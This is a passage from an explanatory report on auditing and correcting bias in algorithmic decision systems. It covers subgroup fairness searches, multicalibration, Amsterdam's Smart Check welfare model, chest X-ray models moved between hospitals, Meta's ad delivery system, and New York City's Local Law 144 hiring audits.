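To find groups with large violations, auditors train a second model to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If it does better than guessing, the people it predicts will be refused are a group with an unusually low approval rate. In the example, a model that predicts refusal for the women of group 2 and approval for everyone else is right for 750 of the 1,000 applicants. When a system approves half of all people, the second model's accuracy always exceeds 50% by twice the violation, which here is 25 percentage points for a violation of 0.125. The auditor does not need to know what other inputs the system uses. To look for gaps in false positive rates, the auditor runs the same search only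 on people without the outcome.

With enough data, the measured violations are close to the true ones for every group in a reasonably simple class, even an infinite one. Weighting each violation by the group's size helps make this possible, but it gives small groups little protection. If the auditor tolerates violations of up to 0.01, a lender that approves half of all applicants could refuse every member of a group that makes up 2% of applicants and still pass.

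The search can also fail. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding these violations is as hard as a problem called weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always solve it, even for groups defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. In practice, researchers use fast methods that often work, such as linear regression. But a regression on sex and group would not detect the problem with the lender above, because approval is unrelated to either one alone, so both would get a weight of zero. Adding an input for the combination solves this, but only if the auditor thinks of the combination first. A search that finds no disadvantaged group is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

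Kearns and colleagues also used the search to train fairer models. In each of thousands of rounds, the second model finds the worst-treated group and the main model incurs a penalty for it. The researchers tried this on data about 1,994 US communities, predicting which would be among the 30% with the most violent crime. They defined the groups by 18 attributes, mostly about race. The resulting models ranged from an error rate of about 12% with a violation of 0.025 in false positive rates to an error rate of 21% with no violation. Always predicting low crime would give an error rate of 30%. These results are for the communities used in training, so the models could do worse on new ones.

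### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, look for groups whose scores are wrong as probabilities. They call a score multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within some tolerance, in every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, and the only requirements are that they are not too small and that a simple rule can identify their members. The algorithm starts with any score and corrects it:

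1. Take the members of one group who have about the same score. Let v be their average score and r the share of them who have the outcome.
2. If r and v differ by more than the tolerance, add r − v to each of their scores, keeping the scores between 0 and 1.
3. Repeat for other groups and scores until none fails the check.

In the lending example at the start, the score of 0.8 was calibrated for group 2's 200 high scorers as a whole, but it could still be too low for the women and too high for the men. With a tolerance of 0.05, one round of corrections gives:

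| High scorers in group 2 | Old score (v) | Share who repay (r) | Correction (r − v) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 men | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Each correction lowers the total squared error by the number of people times (r − v)², or 100 × 0.01 = 1. The total for these 200 people falls from 32 to 30. Correcting one group can introduce errors in an overlapping group, so the algorithm may have to return to the same people several times. It must eventually stop, because every correction reduces the error by at least a fixed amount and the error cannot fall below zero.

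In practice, a developer has to estimate r from a sample. Each correction affects which people the algorithm checks next, so reusing the same records could fit the scores to quirks of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this overfitting by giving the algorithm a slightly noisy value of r only when the current score is clearly off.

They also prove that multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly. The score's average squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds that of the best model in a comparison set by less than six times the tolerance. This guarantee is useful only when the tolerance is very small. At a tolerance of 0.05, it allows up to 0.3 of extra error, but a model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 has an error of at most 0.25.

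The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the basic algorithm checks every group, which is impossible for 206 trillion groups. A second model can instead search for groups that fail the check, as in Kearns and colleagues' method. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this search has the same computational limit, because achieving multicalibration is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning.

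More accurate scores can also widen the gap in decisions. If the lender's threshold is 0.75, it now refuses the 100 men, 70 of whom would repay. Group 2's selection rate falls from 20% to 10%, while group 1's stays at 60%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept such results when the underlying risks differ. They give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A genetic testing company should not lower this group's predicted risk to equalise error rates, but it should still look for differences in risk within the group. They acknowledge that multicalibration cannot correct for outcomes that reflect past discrimination, or help qualified people whom the available data cannot distinguish from others.

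### Auditing many groups with few queries

All these methods need records of many decisions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) proposed a way to audit several groups by querying a model whose owner wants to keep it secret. The auditor picks one person from each group and submits them together. The owner reveals only how the decisions differ between each pair. The average difference in decisions between people from two groups equals the difference between the groups' selection rates, however the auditor pairs them.

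The algorithm, ALeBi, keeps a list of all the patterns of differences that fit the answers so far, and queries the model only about people on whom those patterns disagree. If an auditor instead samples people from each group at random, halving the error takes about four times as many queries. With ALeBi, halving the share of comparisons it gets wrong takes at most about twice as many, and often fewer. This guarantee assumes the auditor knows what general type of model the owner uses.

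Ajarra and Basu tested ALeBi on models they had trained on public datasets, with two groups in the COMPAS data and four in a German credit dataset. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi's estimates were generally much closer to the true gap than estimates from random sampling or from trying to reconstruct the model. However, reconstruction was almost perfect when it identified the right model.

They also tested a version for dishonest owners, which repeats each question with similar people and takes the most common answer. In one COMPAS test with a 40% chance of false answers, its error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error from reconstruction rose from 0 to 0.074. This defence assumes that the model treats similar people alike and that the owner falsifies fewer than half of the answers.

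ALeBi cannot discover new groups, because the auditor defines them in advance by a single attribute. An auditor could treat the 80 cells as values of one attribute, but each query would then need 80 people and return 3,160 pairwise comparisons. ALeBi can still show where a known gap is largest. In the COMPAS test, for example, the racial gap was larger among people with several previous arrests.

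### Does a group need a meaning?

People often object that the groups a search finds may have no social or legal meaning. In the crime experiment, for example, the search could define a group by any weighted sum of 18 statistics about a community. Few people would recognise such a group as their own, and a discrimination claim usually has to concern a characteristic such as race or sex. Kearns and colleagues note that if any set of people can count as a group, every imperfect model is unfair to the group it gets wrong.

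Restricting the search to simple groups prevents that absurdity but does not give the groups social meaning. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do not think the groups need social meaning or an explicit connection to sensitive attributes. They see an advantage in not singling out people by race or sex, which can be illegal. This is a good answer for a developer. If a lender's scores are too low for renters who recently changed jobs, correcting the scores helps those renters whether or not the law protects them.

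Searching for unnamed groups is less useful to an auditor who wants to hold a company accountable. Lum and colleagues stress that no statistic can establish whether the groups are the right ones, because that takes judgement about how people will use the model. An auditor can make the results easier to act on by searching only combinations of two or three protected attributes. A court or a newspaper reader can understand a group such as "Black men under 25", and nobody has to name it before the search.

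The auditor should also search half of the records for a disadvantaged group and test that group on the other half. If all 80 cells had a true selection rate of 50%, the cell with the lowest rate in the first half would average 50% in the second. A gap that appears in both halves is much harder for the company to dismiss as a product of the search.

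## Does a disparity corrected after testing stay corrected in use?

When an audit finds a disparity, the developer can adjust the model until the disparity disappears from the test data. The correction may not last, because later applicants may differ from the people in those data. Amsterdam took more care than most to address disparities when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, but in live use the model was biased again, in the opposite direction.

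### Amsterdam's welfare model

Smart Check predicted whether an application deserved investigation, a judgement caseworkers had previously made. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished joint reporting by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications.

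The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application using 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, and flagged those above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which could have served as a proxy for ethnicity.

As its measure of fairness, the city chose the false positive share, which is the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this with other measures for the original model:

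| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The measures conflict, as they did for COMPAS, because the share of applicants worth investigating differed between the groups. The figures imply that it was 47% for Dutch applicants in the sample and 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

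The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. It did not try to correct any other disparity. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, along with the results for the caseworkers.

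| Screening by | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch more likely | Women more likely |
| Original model | Non-Dutch 30% more likely, non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Men 14% more likely |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Not corrected |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch more likely | Women 22% more likely |

The pilot ran in mid-2023 (June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the city) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Besides reversing the bias, the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, although earlier internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy.

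Members of the project team wanted about another year to refine the model, but the project's manager, Paul de Koning, acknowledged that the city could not rule out that it was discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

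The public Dutch Algorithm Register still reports the finding from before the pilot. Its *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but lists as an advantage that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Why a correction can reverse

Reweighting changes what the model learns about a group's base rate. Suppose 60% of a group's past cases were worth investigating. If the developer gives those cases a weight of 0.83 and the rest a weight of 1.25, the two sets count equally, and the group's rate in the training data is effectively 50%. Smart Check did not have nationality as an input, so the weights could affect its scores only through inputs that correlated with nationality in the old cases. If those inputs relate to nationality differently among new applicants, the correction affects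 the wrong people or is the wrong size.

For example, suppose a model flags anyone who scores above 1, and the scores of people who should not be flagged follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In the old data, these people average 0 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2, so the model wrongly flags 16% of them in group 1 and 24% in group 2. Lowering group 2's scores by 0.3 brings both rates to 16%. But if the original model would have given both groups an average of 0 among new applicants, the same correction lowers group 2's rate to 10% while group 1's stays at 16%, creating a disparity against group 1.

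The correction can also fail if only the base rates change, because

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

If the base rates are 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, a model that wrongly flags 15% of each group must have false positive rates of 28% and 37.5%. More than half of Smart Check's training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If the base rate fell to 7% in both groups and the false positive rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch applicants. A drop in base rates helps to explain why Smart Check flagged too many people, which Lighthouse Reports suggests a higher threshold would have fixed. It cannot explain the reversal by nationality, because it would make the model wrongly flag a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than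 of Dutch applicants.

Caseworkers' judgements could explain part of it. A flag counts as wrong when a caseworker decides that the application didn't need investigating, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Suppose the model flags 300 of 1,000 people in each of two groups, and caseworkers agree with 150 flags in each. If they become more forgiving of one group's mistakes and agree with only 117 of its flags, the share of that group counted as wrongly flagged rises from 15% to 18.3%. That creates a 22% gap between the groups, as large as the one between women and men in the pilot, without any change in the model or the applicants.

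Chance may have contributed too. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, z would be 1.8, just short of significance. If it wrongly flagged 25% and 30.5%, z would be 2.5, which is significant. Women are wrongly flagged about 22% more often in both cases, so that percentage alone can't establish whether the bias against them was real.

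Reweighting for nationality also affected groups that the city was not monitoring. The original model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap. If most of these parents were mothers, the wider gap may have contributed to the bias against women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the correction might leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off without anyone noticing.

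### Corrections that don't travel between hospitals

Amsterdam's experience is one case with many possible causes. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* studied the problem more generally in 2024, training 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from a Boston hospital and testing them on images from elsewhere. The models covered four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients by age, race and sex. Some used standard training, and others used methods designed to remove demographic shortcuts or balance the groups.

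On the Boston images, standard models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The best corrected models closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC, though across the study fairer models were sometimes worse calibrated.

The researchers then checked whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, gaps between age groups in Boston correlated almost perfectly with those elsewhere (0.98). For detecting collapsed lungs, the correlation for groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, and weak in another 3. Accuracy carried over much more reliably, so a hospital could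 confirm a purchased model was still accurate and wrongly assume it was still fair.

The models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest on new images. But a later paper, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), argues that removing demographic information can itself create bias. Its chest X-ray experiment deleted half of the images of women with the disease from both the training and the test data, so it shows what can happen under a known skew but doesn't test moving a model to a new hospital.

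*FairGen* (2026) tests a different remedy, generating artificial medical images for training that represent groups more evenly. On three outside collections of skin, brain and chest images, the method remained competitive in accuracy but improved some measures of fairness while worsening others. The researchers stress that these were benchmark tests, not trials in clinics.

Trials of that kind are hard to find. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that interpret pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the model on data from a centre that had not supplied training data, and 11 compared its accuracy between groups of mothers or pregnancies. None tested a bias correction prospectively, meaning on patients who arrived after the researchers had fixed the method. (Edits to a language model's activations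 raise the same question, although the one that Karvonen and Marks took from invented scenarios did work on real résumés.)

### Correcting while the system runs

A developer can avoid relying on old data by measuring the disparity during use and correcting it continuously. Meta does this for advertisements with its Variance Reduction System, which it built after settling a 2022 lawsuit. The US government had alleged that Meta's algorithms showed housing advertisements to audiences skewed by race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta (2023) said it would also use the system for job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require.

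The system compares two groups of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta. The actual audience is those who see this one. For sex, with women's and men's shares of the views in each audience, Meta calculates

variance = ½ (|difference in women's share| + |difference in men's share|)

If women and men each account for half of the eligible audience's views but women account for 60% of the advertisement's views, the variance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. This is the share of views that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, Meta adds up the differences for four groups, using BISG to estimate who belongs to each. When a group sees too little of an advertisement, the system raises the advertiser's bids for users it predicts will reduce the imbalance. When a group sees too much,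 it lowers bids.

The part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive any user's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the result is the same as if it had used race or sex directly.

The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements with a variance of at most 10%. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the targets were 91.7% for sex and 81.0% for estimated race by the end of 2023, with court oversight until June 27, 2026. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked compliance. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reported that Meta exceeded both targets between May and August 2024, with 95.1% for sex and 85.5% for estimated race among advertisements with more than 1,000 views. Guidehouse recalculated these figures from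 totals that Meta supplied, and the results matched Meta's exactly.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements for things such as hair products, golf and university courses, and labelled one in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience by averaging the audiences of the advertisements with the system on, so those advertisements may look closer to the target than they were.

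Their other results do not depend on that estimate. With the system on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost per person reached was 12.0% higher. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement in four of six comparisons. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it achieves equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The compliance reports could not have revealed it, since they omit cost and the number of people reached.

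Imana and colleagues found other gaps in the official measure:

- It counts views, not people. Showing a job to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times would count as perfect equality.
- It counts every advertisement equally. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it does.
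- It covers only housing. The hair advertisement's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black when labelled as housing, but still 55–60% Black when labelled as a job or credit advertisement.

The loss of reach was avoidable. When the researchers split the same budget equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Meta would have to split the budget itself, because the settlement bars housing advertisers from targeting people by race or sex.

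Court oversight was due to end in June 2026. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated a month earlier, still required advertisers in the United States to label advertisements for financial products. But the job and credit results show that a label does not guarantee a strong correction.

### What continuous monitoring costs

Without monitoring, nobody would have known that Smart Check's bias had reversed. The city would still have had a bias test showing near-equality and the approval of the experts it had consulted. The main drawback of monitoring is that collecting enough cases takes time. If a model wrongly flags 15% of men and 18.3% of women, an auditor needs about 2,000 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the pilot's pace, that would take more than seven months, during which the city would keep investigating people because of a biased model.

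Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests one disparity on a fresh set of cases every month, at the usual 5% significance level, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if the model is fair. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the discovery of real problems.

Monitoring also needs data that may be intrusive to collect. Amsterdam's measure needs relatively little data, only the outcomes for people the model flags. To monitor false positive rates, the city would also have to investigate a random sample of people it had no reason to suspect. Meta has to estimate its users' race, and Guidehouse found in simulated data that the results were sensitive to the minimum confidence Meta required to use an estimate.

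These costs are a good reason to test a corrected model silently first, on new applications that caseworkers still decide. Amsterdam did something like this with its original model, when staff rechecked flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants. Doing the same with the reweighted model on applications from 2023 might have revealed the reversal before it affected anyone. Monitoring would still have been necessary, because applicants and caseworkers can change after a successful trial.

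### Should the city have built it at all?

Many critics opposed Smart Check even with better monitoring. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and their algorithm gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) called for a ban on using nationality and ethnicity to score people's risk of crime or fraud. Such a ban would not have changed Smart Check, which used neither but at first still wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often.

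Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the experiment itself. In March 2022, it told the city that screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The arithmetic supports its concern. If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, a model that caught 80% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 10% of honest applicants would flag 24 fraudulent applicants and 97 honest ones. The city could answer that it was looking for errors of all kinds, which are more common than fraud.

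Defenders of the project reply that cancelling it did not remove the bias. The city went back to caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam has promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

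This is a strong argument against the view that stopping a model ends discrimination. It does little to defend Smart Check, which led to more investigations than the caseworkers did and was barely better at choosing whom to investigate. It also doesn't address the position of council members such as Anke van der Vliet, who says they had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. They wanted the city to work on the rising cost of living and on its distrust of claimants.

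De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model could also be biased, and its bias could shift after testing. But a person it wrongly flagged would receive an unnecessary offer of help instead of being investigated.

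## What must audits report by law, and what do the reports show?

Amsterdam chose to test Smart Check for bias, but some bias audits are required by law. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely on certain kinds of hiring software to commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

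### What the law covers

Local Law 144 applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight, no matter how many applicants the score eliminates.

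The auditor must be independent of the company. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes what the report must contain. If a tool selects applicants, the report gives each group's selection rate. If the tool only scores them, the report gives each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The report must also include impact ratios, and it must give all these figures by sex, by race and by every combination of the two.

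The report must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor may omit ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the report doesn't have to cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Other laws cover discrimination, and a different city agency enforces them.

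### A published report, line by line

Eightfold AI sells software that rates how well a candidate's skills and experience match a job, from zero to five stars in half-star steps. The company's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) covers assessments from January 2024 to December 2025. Eightfold ran the tests itself, and an outside firm, BABL AI, audited them. The table shows some of the groups.

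| Group | Candidates | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.4 million | 62.8% | 1.000 |
| Men | 13.4 million | 60.5% | 0.962 |
| Hispanic | 2.1 million | 67.2% | 1.000 |
| Black | 2.2 million | 64.8% | 0.965 |
| White | 5.3 million | 64.8% | 0.964 |
| Asian | 4.9 million | 63.0% | 0.938 |
| Hispanic women | 1.2 million | 70.5% | 1.000 |
| White men | 2.3 million | 62.2% | 0.882 |
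| Asian women | 1.6 million | 62.1% | 0.880 |

Every ratio is above 0.8, and with so many candidates, chance has almost no effect on the figures. They are good evidence that, across all of Eightfold's clients combined, the model puts similar shares of each large group above the middle of the scale. Eightfold also writes that women outscored men in every racial group, but its own table shows that Asian men had a scoring rate of 64.1%, 2 percentage points higher than Asian women.

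More than 60% of every group in the table scored "above the median", partly because Eightfold also counts candidates who score exactly the median. The model gives only 11 different scores, so many candidates must tie. Counting ties can hide a gap between groups. Suppose 40% of group 1 scores above the median and another 22% exactly at it, while 30% of group 2 scores above it and 32% at it. With ties counted, both groups have a scoring rate of 62% and the ratio is 1. Without them, the rates are 40% and 30% and the ratio is 0.75.

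The median also has little to do with how employers choose. A company with 500 applicants for one job won't interview the top 250, and ratios usually fall as an employer becomes more selective. If scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, the published rates for Hispanic and Asian women would put their averages 0.23 standard deviations apart. A cutoff that 10% of Hispanic women met would then be met by 6.5% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.65 instead of 0.88. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the true ratio could be higher or lower, and nobody can calculate it from a scoring rate at the median.

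The report also pools data from all employers and jobs. The pymetrics records showed that pooled ratios can hide adverse impact in individual positions, so an employer cannot tell from Eightfold's figures how the model treats that employer's applicants.

Finally, the published ratios cover only about 24% of records for sex and 15% for race. Eightfold left out 75.0 million records from the comparison by sex and 85.6 million from the comparison by race because it did not know those candidates' sex or race.

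Gerchick and colleagues suggest a way to show how much such gaps could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s are selected, and x applicants in the whole sample are of unknown group, the group's selection rate must lie between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower figure comes from assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and none were selected, and the upper figure from assuming that all belong to it and all were selected. For the men in Eightfold's report, this gives an impact ratio between 0.15 and 1.50. Both extremes are implausible. A milder assumption is that the unknown records are half men and half women, and that these women scored as well as the women who stated their sex. The ratio for men would then drop below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 only if fewer than 47% of the unknown men reached the median, compared with 60.5% of the known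 men. That would require a much larger gap between men and women in the unknown records than in the known ones.

### Audits without real applicants

An employer that has never asked applicants for their race or sex has no labelled records to audit. The law allows the audit to use "test data" instead, meaning any data that do not come from real use of the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of audit reports, and some of these data could not have revealed any bias. One auditor used a random number generator to score made-up applicants. Random scores put about half of every large group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. In another report, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Warden AI's 2024 audit of the hiring vendor Beamery relied entirely on test data, and its dashboard marked every result green.

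Test data can be useful for paired-input tests, but they cannot show what share of a company's real Black or female applicants the tool rejects. A ratio of 0.95 from 24 million real assessments is therefore not comparable to a ratio of 0.95 from invented applicants.

### What 116 audits show

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios were for races or combinations of race and sex.

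A few low ratios can easily arise by chance, because sex, seven racial categories and their combinations produce up to 23 ratios per audit, some of them for tiny groups. The low ratios therefore do not mean that half the tools discriminate. Of the sets of results with a low ratio, 41% had a non-White group below four fifths of the White rate, while the rest showed no clear pattern. That looks like a mixture of real disparities and noise. The reports need significance tests to separate the two, but the law does not require them.

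Other results are hard to interpret for simpler reasons. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the divisor is the highest group's rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 62%, the researchers could not tell what job the tool was screening for. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to contain some of the same results. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so a report posted by JetBlue may describe applicants to a clothing store.

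In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no group label. Under Gerchick and colleagues' bounds, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% under the assumption that unlabeled applicants were distributed among groups the same way as labeled ones.

### Who publishes, and who checks?

Few employers publish audit reports or the required notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted an audit report and 13 that had posted the notice. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although nearly all of them use software to manage applications.

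These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer may have published no report because it uses no such tool, or because it decided that its tool falls outside the city's narrow definition. Outsiders can't tell these employers from ones that are ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call null compliance. Employers can also decide that a tool falls outside the definition after seeing how it performs, so the published ratios may look better than those of tools in general.

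The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had taken action.

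Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly, including better reviews of published audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. An applicant can rarely tell that an unpublished audit should exist, so a system that waits for complaints will probably keep missing most violations. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

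### How independent are the auditors?

The Comptroller's list of potential violations included doubts about some auditors' independence. Companies choose and pay their auditors and can influence what those auditors see. BABL AI states that its fee from Eightfold was fixed and did not depend on the verdict. A fixed fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an audit firm still has a reason to please its client, who will need another audit next year.

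The verdicts have no basis in the law. Eightfold "passed" on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment, which are BABL AI's own categories. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor, unnamed in their text, that awarded passes even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything. Companies may not publish failures, so this alone doesn't prove the auditor was lenient.

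Gerchick and colleagues recommend public guidelines for reaching a verdict and more access for auditors, including to a tool's inner workings. They also raise the possibility of licensing auditors. For a law based on impact ratios, access to complete decision records probably matters more than access to a model's internals, since the ratios depend only on what the tool decided and about whom.

### The retreat from disparate impact in Washington

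Impact ratios matter in US law mainly as evidence of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department went further and issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines.

*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports the department's argument that the guidelines threaten employers with liability for effects alone and so push them to consider race when they hire. In the department's view, disparate-impact law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Ordinary selection methods such as aptitude tests would be presumed job-related. Applicants would have to show that the method itself caused the gap and that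 another method would work equally well with less harm. An impact ratio alone cannot establish likely intent, causation or a less harmful alternative.

On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the four-fifths rule and the other selection standards in its 1978 guidelines, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the commission also voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex. The commission had used these data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

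Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because that liability rests on the Civil Rights Act, which neither vote changes, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. Local Law 144 also remains in force, because it is a city law and never depended on a ratio of 0.8. However, it takes its racial categories from a federal report on employers' workforces, apparently the one the EEOC has voted to end, so the city may need to write its own definitions.

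### States and the European Union

States have taken the opposite approach, but they have not copied New York's audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes two recent laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. It also requires employers to disclose their use of AI to workers, although the state has postponed the detailed rules.

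Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants and workers about such tools from October 2027. It doesn't require audits, but courts may consider an employer's bias tests when they judge a discrimination claim. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a provision that took effect in October 2026 also prevents employers from defending themselves by blaming the tool. This gives employers a reason to test even if nobody will read the results, and to test the positions they fill, since pooled figures from other companies would be weak evidence in court.

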